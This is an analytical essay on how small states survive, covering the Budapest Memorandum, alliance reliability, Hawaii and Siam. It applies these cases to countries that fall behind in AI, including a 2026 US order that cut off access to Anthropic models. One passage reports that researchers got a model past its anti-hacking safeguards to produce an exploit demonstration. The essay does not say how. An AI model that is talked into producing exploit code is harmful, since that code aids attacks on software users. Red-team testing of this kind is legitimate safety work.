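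When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, although it could not launch the weapons. On 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest. In exchange, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and it sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996.

The memorandum has six short paragraphs.

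| | What the three powers promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine | Russia invaded |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to control it | Russia imposed trade embargoes from 2014 |
| 4 | To seek immediate UN Security Council action if Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Probably never applied; Russia vetoed an American draft resolution in 2022 |
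| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with an exception for some cases of self-defence | None of them has |
| 6 | To consult, together with Ukraine, if questions arose about these promises | Helped to settle a dispute over an island in 2003; Russia stayed away in 2014 |

None of this obliged anyone to fight for Ukraine, send weapons or impose sanctions. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Russia Without Law* (2022) concludes that only Russia broke the memorandum, while the United States and Britain did what they had promised. The help they gave after 2014 went beyond the memorandum's text.

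The Budapest Memorandum looked stronger than it was, partly by design. The English text offers "assurances", while the equally valid Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees" (Soldatenko 2023, *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*). Ukraine's parliament had insisted on guarantees in a legal document, but the United States would not give Ukraine the kind of commitment it gave its allies. The vague wording let each side describe the deal as it wished. American negotiators also promised orally that the United States would respond to any Russian violation, but apparently nobody discussed how. Lawyers still disagree about whether the memorandum is a binding treaty.

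Ukraine's leaders recognized the threat from Russia. *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025) recounts that the Russian parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in 1993, during the talks. Ukraine drafted a treaty that would have required the other signatories to consult on helping it and on sanctions against an aggressor. It settled for less because its economy was in crisis and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm.

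It is unclear whether Ukraine could have kept the nuclear weapons. Steven Pifer, who helped negotiate the memorandum for the United States, told Averre in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* that most of the maintenance facilities were in Russia and would have been hugely expensive to replace. The historians Serhii Plokhii and Mary Sarotte reply that Ukraine had uranium, skilled engineers and missile factories, so it could eventually have overcome this problem. But that would have taken years, during which Ukraine would probably have been an outcast and Russia might have attacked.

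Stronger wording alone might not have saved Ukraine either. The United States withheld a guarantee because it did not want to risk war with Russia, and it would have been reluctant whatever the text said. The Baltic states also border Russia and are much smaller than Ukraine, but they joined NATO in 2004 and Russia has not invaded them. They have a stronger promise, and allied troops on their soil now make it more believable. Ukraine had neither, and within two years it gave up its nuclear weapons, and with them its bargaining power, in return for promises that were supposed to last indefinitely.

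### How often allies keep their promises

Early studies of alliance reliability found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected that many alliances promise only neutrality or consultation, or apply only to certain enemies. After checking what each treaty required, they found that states had honoured 74.5% of the commitments triggered by war between 1816 and 1944.

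Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found a steep decline.

| Share of commitments honoured | 1816–1944 | 1945–2003 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alliances | 66% | 22% | 50% |
| Defence pacts | 61% | 14% | 41% |

Based on figures in *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), allies honoured about 36 of 59 defence-pact commitments before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards. This comparison rests on few cases.

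Storm shows that this method is a poor guide to recent alliances, so the result is less worrying for small states that rely on defence pacts than it first appears. An ally counts as having helped only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 soldiers in battle. In 1958 China shelled islands that Taiwan held, and the United States sent missiles and used warships to escort Taiwan's supply convoys. Taiwan kept the islands, but the data record a broken American promise. The United States had promised to defend both sides in the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, so it could not have kept both promises. The data also leave out the only time NATO has invoked Article 5, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

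Attackers also choose which alliances to test. In an invented example of 100 alliances, 80 are firm, with a 90% chance that the ally would fight, and 20 are doubtful, with a 20% chance. Attackers can roughly tell them apart, so they attack 5% of the firm alliances and half of the doubtful ones, or 4 and 10 respectively. Allies fight in 5.6 of those 14 cases on average, so measured reliability is 40%, even though the average alliance is 76% reliable and the firm ones deter nearly all attackers.

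Storm's figures fit this explanation. Wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards, and the later alliances that were tested mostly belonged to fairly weak states. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* provides more direct evidence that a potential attacker is less likely to start a dispute with a state whose allies have promised to defend it.

However, an untested alliance may not be reliable. Nieman and Gibler argue that alliances in peaceful regions rarely break because members hardly ever call on them. Luxembourg's NATO membership may have deterred attackers, or there may have been no attacker to deter since the Cold War. So neither the low rate at which allies honored their commitments after 1945 nor the decades of peace show whether NATO would defend Luxembourg. A small state can judge its allies better by whether they would lose something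 themselves if it fell, and whether their troops are already in place.

### The small states that no longer exist

Studying only today's small states leaves out those that did not survive. In 1860 a list of rich and secure small states would have included Frankfurt, a free city of bankers that hosted the assembly of the German Confederation. It had kept its independence in 1803, lost it in 1806 and regained it in 1815. In 1866 Prussia annexed it for good and demanded an enormous payment from its citizens. No power was willing to fight Prussia over Frankfurt. Luxembourg, whose control mattered a great deal to France, received its international guarantee the following year.

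Maass has counted small states from 1648 to 2016 to see how many the international system left alive. Kolnberger reports some of the totals.

| | Small states | International setting |
|---|---|---|
| After 1648 | up to 427 | Balance of power, with the Holy Roman Empire intact |
| 1813 | 77 | Napoleon's domination of Europe |
| 1945 | 50 | End of the Second World War |
| 1973 | 106 | Cold War and decolonisation |

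The first two figures are for Europe and the last two for the world, so the nineteenth-century decline was steeper than the table shows. German and Italian unification accounted for part of that decline. The number has risen slowly since 1973.

The publisher's summary of Maass's book *Small states in world politics* concludes from these swings that small states' security depends on the international system and not on their own foreign policies. The count does support the claim that the system matters a great deal, because hundreds of governments can't all have become incompetent at foreign policy between 1789 and 1813.

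But there are problems with going further. Kolnberger objects that Maass compares very different things, since a territory under the emperor in 1650 was not sovereign in the way Iceland is. Maass also defines small states as those that are individually irrelevant to the system, according to Wivel (2019) in *Book review*. States chosen for their irrelevance will seem to have little control over their fate. And a count of survivors can't show why one state survived and another did not. The system may determine roughly how many small states last, while their own choices help decide which ones, as when Schaumburg-Lippe joined Napoleon's league in time and Finland fought.

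Survivorship bias is a smaller problem for the period since 1945, because so few states have been destroyed by force that today's small states include nearly all those that existed in the period. Some, such as the Comoros, are poor, while others, such as Luxembourg, are rich, so small states have generally been safe but not always prosperous. The longer record suggests this safety may not last. The present number of small states depends on conditions that have held for about eighty years, and the Holy Roman Empire protected its members for much longer before it ended.

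### What was missing when protection failed

In most of these cases, protection failed even though rules existed. The imperial territories had courts, the Baltic states had treaties with both their neighbours, and Ukraine had the UN Charter as well as the memorandum. Only Melos had almost no legal protection.

None of these weak states had a second strong power that could reach it in time, would lose something if it fell, and would not be bought off or scared away by the aggressor. Sparta could not safely cross the sea. France had beaten Austria and given Prussia a share of the land. Germany had traded away its interest in the Baltic coast. The United States had a stake in Ukraine, but Russia's nuclear weapons kept American troops out of the war.

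Four failures can't prove that protection depends on a strong outside power with its own stake in the outcome, because states that survived might have lacked one too. The Holy Roman Empire is a better test, since its small territories had the same courts and nearly the same laws in 1787 and 1803. In 1787, Prussia and Hanover were willing to enforce a ruling on behalf of a tiny county. By 1803, Austria had been beaten, Prussia stood to gain from dividing up the small territories, and the courts no longer protected them. Kuwait had a strong outside power with a stake in its survival, and it regained its independence.

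A state's own resistance matters less consistently. It preserved Finland and Ukraine as states, though with terrible losses, because both could hurt the attacker badly enough to change its plans. Melos also resisted, and in response the Athenians killed its men, whom they might otherwise have left alive to pay tribute. For a state that can't do serious damage, fighting makes sense mainly if help is actually coming and fighting gives it time to arrive.

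Protection also tends to fail for many states at once, because they all depend on the same balance of power among stronger states. The Diet abolished 112 territories in a single decision, and the Soviet Union took over three countries within days. A long record of safety is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A small imperial abbey could have been independent for several centuries in 1790 and still have lost its territory by 1803.

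## The difference between being small and being behind in technology

An imperial abbey in 1790, Estonia in 1939 and Luxembourg today had much the same technology as the states that could have conquered them, only less of it. Luxembourg's hospitals and banks buy the same machines and software as Germany's. The third premise of the argument is that a country far behind in AI would be weak in the same way. The nineteenth century is a better test of that premise than any later period, because a few countries then had weapons, ships and machines that most of the world could not make and often could not buy.

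A country can be much larger than another and still be behind it in technology. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, China had perhaps 400 million people and the United Kingdom about 26 million. A British force of around 20,000, with steamers that could tow warships upriver, made China hand over Hong Kong and open five ports. Belgium was a small neutral state under a great-power guarantee much like Luxembourg's, yet in 1885 its king, Leopold II, acquired the Congo, which is more than 70 times the size of Belgium.

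In the earlier cost-benefit test, C was the strong state's cost of fighting and of holding the territory. C is low against a small modern state because the attacker can bring far more soldiers and equipment. It can also be low against a very large country that is far behind in technology. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and gunboats killed more than 10,000 men from a Sudanese army about twice its size and lost about 50 of its own.

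A technological lead does not always give control. By the 1950s rifles and explosives were cheap enough, and nationalism strong enough, for much poorer peoples to make an occupation unbearable. France had jets, helicopters and some 400,000 troops in Algeria and still left in 1962. How much a lag harms the weaker side depends on whether it can get something that hurts the stronger side.

### Counting the states that disappeared

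Fazal's data are a poor guide to countries that were behind in technology, because most of those countries lacked the diplomatic recognition needed for inclusion. The standard list she used has 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas.

*Before Colonization* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2025) uses a much fuller list of states than the standard one and finds that there were more states in 1825 than there are now. A review in the Asian Review of Books gives the book's total for 1820 as about 219. The two counts converge around the First World War, when the standard list had fewer than 50 states, which implies a net loss of well over 150 states in less than a century. In a Rorotoko piece presenting the book (2025), Butcher and Griffiths suggest that this may be the largest extinction of states in history.

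The total depends on what counts as a state. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) requires at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant outsiders. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher, 2013) used an earlier version's threshold of 100,000 people and counted 134 states in 1816, but it found the same steep decline, with the lowest point in 1912.

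The codebook lists 120 states added in the second version. Only two, Jabal Shammar in Arabia and Aussa in the Horn of Africa, lasted beyond 1911. Nearly half ended between 1880 and 1911, mostly in Africa and South-East Asia, when European armies had repeating rifles, machine guns and quinine against malaria. The researchers were looking for nineteenth-century states that other lists had missed, so these 120 are not a fair sample.

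Industrial powers did not destroy all of them either. Twelve were German states that ended in 1866, nearly all because Prussia absorbed them or drew them into its new federation. Siam, now Thailand, destroyed the kingdom of Vientiane in 1827. Many of the others also differed from European states in organisation as well as technology. Butcher and Griffiths find that most non-Western states ruled through vassals who had considerable autonomy, which probably made it harder to raise taxes and armies against an invader. Even so, being behind was far more dangerous in the nineteenth century than being small has been since 1945.

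### Outside the rules

Countries had to meet a "standard of civilisation" to share in the restraint that European powers showed towards each other's colonies. A civilised state was expected to have courts that protected foreigners and their property, a working administration and diplomacy conducted in the European manner. European governments and lawyers set these requirements and judged whether a country had met them.

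*Sovereign equality as misrecognition* (Zarakol, 2018) quotes a ranking of peoples that the Scottish jurist James Lorimer set out in 1883. He held that European states and the independent states of the Americas were entitled to full political recognition, Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan to partial recognition, and the rest of mankind only to recognition as human beings. John Stuart Mill even argued that no conduct towards a "barbarous people" could violate the law of nations, as Goettlich recounts.

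Partial recognition had some value, since all five countries Lorimer named were still formally independent in 1914. But each had signed treaties that let foreigners be tried by their own consuls and limited its freedom to set tariffs. In 1856 the great powers formally committed to respecting the territorial integrity of the Ottoman Empire (Lorimer's "Turkey"), but European states kept taking its provinces. In 1878, after Russia defeated the empire, they settled the consequences largely without its input.

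*Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991) found statistically that countries the West recognised as sovereign were much less likely to become colonies than those it did not recognise. It attributes this to membership of a community whose members treated each other differently from outsiders, and suggests that the balance of power is unlikely to explain it. But Europeans tended to recognise countries that were already hard to conquer, so some of the apparent protection from recognition may have come from strength.

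A country that falls behind in AI today starts from a better legal position than most of these states had. The United Nations Charter protects every member, and no government can openly claim that the ban on conquest excludes peoples it considers uncivilised. The closest nineteenth-century equivalent is therefore a country that Europeans and Americans had fully accepted as a state, such as Hawaii.

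### Hawaii

In November 1843 Britain and France pledged to treat Hawaii as an independent state and "never to take possession" of it, in the text reproduced in the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28*. No other country in Oceania had that status at the time, according to Ka Wai Ola. Images of Old Hawaiʻi lists later treaties with Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Austria-Hungary and others. Hawaii had five treaties and conventions with the United States between 1826 and 1887.

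The United States had not joined the declaration between Britain and France, which restrained the two powers most likely to compete with the Americans for Hawaii. The islands gradually moved closer to the United States. In 1851 the king, afraid of a French attack, signed a deed that would hand the country to the United States only in an emergency. According to the University of Texas at Austin, Hawaii had the finest harbour in the middle of the Pacific, but the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, rejected annexation.

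An 1875 treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free. Sugar soon dominated the economy, and its planters, many of American descent, dominated politics. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1887, the United States also obtained the exclusive right to use Pearl Harbor. In 1890 Congress abolished the duty on all imported sugar and paid a bounty to American growers, so Hawaii lost its advantage. Annexation would have given the planters the bounty. The United States, Hawaii's patron, had unintentionally created a group inside the country that stood to gain from ending its independence.

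President Grover Cleveland, in his *Message Regarding Hawaiian Annexation* of December 1893, recounted what followed almost hour by hour. On Saturday 14 January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani gave up, for the time being, a plan for a new constitution. The same day a group of mostly foreign residents formed a thirteen-man "committee of safety". On Monday more than 160 American marines landed with two pieces of artillery, over the protests of the Hawaiian government. Honolulu was calm, and the troops took up a position near the palace, far from most American homes and businesses.

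On Tuesday the committee proclaimed a new government from the steps of a building 76 yards from the marines. The American minister, John Stevens, who had lobbied for annexation for months, recognised the new government within the hour, before it held the police station. The queen still had at least 500 armed men, enough to defeat the committee easily but not the United States. She surrendered to the United States under protest, and only until it had looked at the facts and reinstated her. A treaty of annexation reached the American Senate 32 days after the committee first met.

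Her appeal nearly worked. Cleveland took office that March, withdrew the treaty and sent an investigator, who found that Stevens had made the overthrow possible. Cleveland called the landing an act of war and rejected "one law for a strong nation and another for a weak one". He offered to help restore the queen if she granted an amnesty. She hesitated before agreeing, and the new government then refused to step down. Cleveland passed the matter to Congress, which did not restore her.

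The new government could not get two-thirds of the Senate to approve annexation either, and declared itself a republic in 1894. In July 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed the islands by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. In *S.J.Res. 19* (1993), Congress apologised for the overthrow a hundred years later and acknowledged that recognising the new government had violated treaties. Under the resolution's terms, the apology does not settle any claims.

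Hawaii is an imperfect example of technological lag. Its government used telephones, and its palace had electric light before the White House did. In size, isolation and dependence on one export, it was more like modern Iceland than the Sudan. It lacked a second power willing to defend it and a general rule against annexation that other states would enforce. The case counts against relying on the patron's own institutions, because even a president who thought Hawaii was in the right could not undo what a US minister and 160 marines had done in two days.

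### How Siam, Ethiopia and Japan kept their independence

Siam, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina, survived through the rivalry between Britain and France and by making concessions to both. In an 1855 treaty with Britain, it capped import duties at 3% and gave up the right to try British subjects in its own courts. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to most of what is now Laos. It later ceded more land to France and four Malay states to Britain.

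Fazal's data suggest that being a buffer between the British and French empires should have made Siam less likely to survive. It survived partly because the two rivals could make a believable promise to each other. In 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of Siam's central river basin, where neither wanted to meet the other's army. Siam's rulers also centralised the administration and hired foreign advisers, which gave the empires fewer excuses to intervene. But the rulers could only choose what to concede, and if either empire had collapsed, the other would have had little reason to stay out of Siam.

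Ethiopia bought rifles from European powers and used them to defeat Italy. The Italian text of an 1889 treaty required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. Emperor Menelik II rejected the Italian reading and kept importing rifles from France, Russia and, at first, Italy. Most African rulers could not do the same, because the colonial powers had agreed in 1890 to restrict the sale of modern firearms across much of the continent. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army of around 100,000, most of them with rifles, destroyed an Italian force of under 18,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

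Ethiopia had closed the gap with weapons it could not make itself, so the gap stayed closed only while rifles decided battles. In October 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, and it took the capital in seven months, although Ethiopia was by then a member of the League of Nations. Earlier, Menelik's armies had used their rifles to conquer neighbouring kingdoms such as Gomma, which Butcher and Griffiths list as ending in 1886.

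Japan was behind in technology but caught up. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1858 Japan had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The government that took power in 1868 hired thousands of foreign experts, introduced conscription and built railways, schools and arsenals. Japan recovered jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899 and defeated Russia in 1905, largely with battleships it had bought from Britain. By the time it regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, it had annexed Korea.

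Catching up was the most complete of the three solutions, but few countries could have copied Japan. It had more than 30 million people, a fairly literate population and a government that could tax them. It also had half a century between the Americans' arrival and the war with Russia, and foreigners willing to sell it nearly everything. A country trying to catch up in AI would need chips and models to remain on sale, and it might have much less time.

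### Falling behind without being conquered

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a leader in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all others combined, by growing faster for long enough. The norm against conquest does not prohibit this, because the leader would not have to attack anyone and no rule forbids a country from getting rich.

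When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that growth might instead accelerate once AI and robots can do nearly all work. At present a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly. If it could build them, more output would mean more labour, which would mean more output again. He models this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

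Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant, the same for every country. Suppose a leading bloc produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, they neither trade nor copy from each other, and k is 0.0005. The leader initially grows at 3% a year (0.0005 × 60) and the rest at 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
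| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown at a steady 3%, the leader's share would be 60% in every row. The equation gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then. For most of the period, the changes do not seem very alarming. By the end, the rest of the world is nearly three times richer, but its share has fallen from 40% to 2%.

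A country that produced 25% of world output, roughly the American share, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another, because together they would be the larger economy. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to other output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

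No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive at first. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this expense if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get trade terms that preserved its lead. Members of a leading bloc would have another reason for caution. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country doesn't have this problem, because its government can stop a faction from breaking away.

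A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the energy available in space would keep its share even after others had copied its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of that energy.

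He calls the whole argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Powell's work on the commitment problem suggests that they might, if they foresaw the outcome early enough. He is most uncertain about how quickly technology would spread to the countries behind and how hard the leader would try to prevent it.

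### How quickly AI capability spreads

Because copying is easier than inventing, Japan and later China grew faster than the countries ahead of them. AI has been easy to copy so far. Davidson notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, a single published graph helped others reproduce the approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon built a comparable model, R1. Developers can also train their own models on the answers a rival's model gives to paying customers.

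Davidson expects much of this to continue, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. German workers might use an American system to learn how to build better robots in a German factory, and the robots would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

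The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports the optimists about the time lag. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Modern battleships, by contrast, did not become 13 times cheaper between 1904 and 1905.

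But a short lag in time can mean a large gap in power. If a system's useful output doubles at a regular interval, the leader's output is 2^(lag/doubling time) times the follower's.

| Follower's lag | Output doubles every 2 years | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |

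The numbers are illustrative, and no benchmark measures power this way. They show how a six-month lag could be a nuisance now and a disaster later, even if it stays at six months. A given capability gets cheaper over time, but this is only partly reassuring, because the leading models will be more capable by the time a government can afford this year's.

Having the model is also different from having the computers to run it. A country with an open-weight model as good as the leader's but a fiftieth of the chips could run about a fiftieth as many copies. It would be weak in the way Luxembourg is, with less of the same thing, and the protections that work for small states would have a reasonable chance of working for it. A country whose models are several generations behind is closer to the position of the Sudanese at Omdurman, however much it spends on chips.

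Even a brief gap in technology can be decisive if the leader uses it. In 1866 Austria's army was about as large as Prussia's, but its infantry still loaded their rifles from the muzzle. Prussian soldiers had breech-loaders, which let them fire several times as fast and reload lying down. Prussia also had better staff work and made better use of its railways, so the rifle was only part of the reason it won in seven weeks. Austria began converting its rifles to breech-loaders the following year, after Prussia had already reorganised Germany.

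## Access to advanced AI for countries that do not build it

A country that is behind in AI can benefit from frontier models by renting them from a foreign company, as almost every country now does. Its hospitals and banks can then be nearly as well equipped as the leader's. This access works as a new form of shelter. It is mainly economic, but it also matters for defence, because a model that finds security flaws in software helps whoever has it first.

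Countries that do not build advanced AI have only two possible patrons, the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that these two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them.

### Restricted releases in spring 2026

Until 2026, almost any customer who could pay had access to the best American models. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Anton Leicht recounts in Asterisk that the first list included no firm or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to add more users, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage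 of computing power. By late May a few American firms had a head start of about two months.

The caution about releasing Mythos was defensible, since the model could have helped attackers too. Foreigners still benefited from its use. Mythos had found more than 6,200 serious software flaws by June, according to InfoQ (2026), and when a company repairs a widely used program, users in Reykjavik get the repair as well as users in New York. But Icelanders had to use weaker tools to check software used only in Iceland.

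### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 had strict safeguards against hacking and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release.

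On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model.

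The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere.

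British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can cut off infrastructure they control. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

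The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's previous best public model still worked.

On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. By then OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

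### How reliable the shelter was

Britain gave Singapore nearly four years' notice before withdrawing its troops, and the United States gave Iceland about six months. Foreign users who lost access to an AI model in June 2026 got no notice. A company can disable a model the same evening, without the months of work needed to move a garrison.

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts mostly support this. Americans lost access to the models too, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Fable 5 would be back as soon as possible. There is no sign that Washington used the cut-off to demand anything from its allies.

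Dependence can hurt people even when no one means them harm, as it hurt Luxembourg's savers when Belgium devalued their shared currency in 1982. A friendly supplier does not guarantee access either. Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers and publicly disagreed with the US order restricting its model, but it obeyed. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the US government had no clear public process for restricting a model. Allies therefore had no criteria to meet and no procedure for objecting. The government's power over them was close to what Pettit calls domination, the power to interfere at will.

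Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that cutting off a country's access to advanced AI may weaken only its defenders. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models or misuse closed models through ordinary accounts. A government could then face attacks that use AI nearly as capable as the best models while its own cyber agency waits for permission to use those models.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect more restrictions after June's, because governments tend to reuse powers that have worked once. The limits on GPT-5.6, imposed within the same month, support this view. Both also consider whether June was an aberration, since access came back within weeks and AI companies, which earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, have good reason to lobby against cut-offs. One episode is not enough to estimate how often access will fail, but it shows that the United States can withdraw access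 without notice from its closest allies.

### The permanent periphery

Leicht expects access to become less reliable. American companies and officials have three reasons to ration the best models: rivals can copy them, criminals can misuse them, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. Serving trusted and American customers first helps with all three problems.

Leicht thinks a delay of a few months in access would often matter, because in cyber conflict or financial trading an older model may have to compete with an opponent's newer one. He also doubts that companies just behind the frontier can stay that close as the cost of computing power grows.

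Countries without frontier AI would still get richer and healthier by today's standards. But their exports, such as Japanese machines or Milanese suits, would buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy, and AI powers would need less and less of what they had. Leicht calls this the "permanent periphery". People there would live well but have no say in how the world changes, and they could do little if a hegemon made demands.

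Leicht worries most that governments will make this worse by trying to protect themselves. A country that forces its firms to use inferior domestic AI makes them less competitive. The firms then need protection from foreign rivals, their customers face higher costs and ask for protection too, and rejoining the world market becomes more painful each year. The country ends up with a second-rate version of what the AI power already makes, so it has little to offer in trade.

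Leicht's argument depends heavily on how much a short lag matters, which he concedes is uncertain. He expects Germany and Japan to lose economic weight, so in a sense he is predicting that middle powers will become small states. Iceland could hardly suffer the same loss, because it never had that weight. Its leverage in the cod wars came from its location.

That could still be bad for the existing small states. Luxembourg's safety depends partly on organisations in which Germany and France have influence, and those organisations would protect it less if their largest members became weak too.

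### Who would keep the value

A more hopeful view is that AI raises the value of whatever it can't replace. A model may design a drug, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. Leicht himself makes this case in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, where he advises middle powers to buy AI cheaply and own the bottlenecks between AI and its results, such as factories, robots and industrial data.

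A standard economic formula shows when this would work. Let A be the amount of AI and K the amount of everything that works alongside it, such as factories and skilled workers. Total output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) describes how easily AI can replace the other inputs. It is negative when replacement is hard and positive when it is easy. Suppose A and K both start at 1, then A grows tenfold while K stays the same. The results below assume that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

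| | Hard to replace (ρ = −1) | Easy to replace (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.8 times as large | 4.3 times as large |
| Share going to owners of K (50% before) | 91% | 24% |
| Income of owners of K | 3.3 times as large | 2.1 times as large |

The owners of factories and skills get richer in both cases, but in the second their share of income falls by half. This is a small-scale version of the periphery Leicht describes.

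The first column seems more realistic for the next few years, because nobody can yet replace a car plant or a clinical trial with computing power. Later, AI and robots could help the United States build its own plants, which would make the second column more likely. The formula also assumes that AI companies compete, which keeps their prices down.

A country may earn a good income from thousands of ordinary factories without gaining any leverage over others. The Netherlands has more leverage because one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht argues that a country like Germany could gain leverage too, because an AI power in a close race would want allies with industries that its AI could make more productive. That leverage would fade if one side won the race, much as Iceland's did when the Soviet Union collapsed.

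Luxembourg looks the most exposed of the three small states, since Leicht warns against relying on knowledge services that AI can replace or move abroad. But its investment funds are there partly because of its laws and taxes, which a better model in California doesn't replace. Iceland sells electricity, which AI companies need in enormous quantities but can also buy elsewhere. Singapore has chip factories and one of the world's busiest ports.

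### Five strategies for keeping access

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the research institute Chatham House, sets out ways for countries to gain more control over AI. The table draws partly on its analysis and compares five strategies and how each would have fared in June 2026.

| Strategy | Protects mainly against | Main price | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
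| Alignment with one power | Being last in line for chips and models | Less freedom in other dealings, especially with the rival power | Allies lost access along with everyone else |
| Specialising in a bottleneck | Having nothing to bargain with | Large investment in a position that may become obsolete | Earned nobody an exemption |
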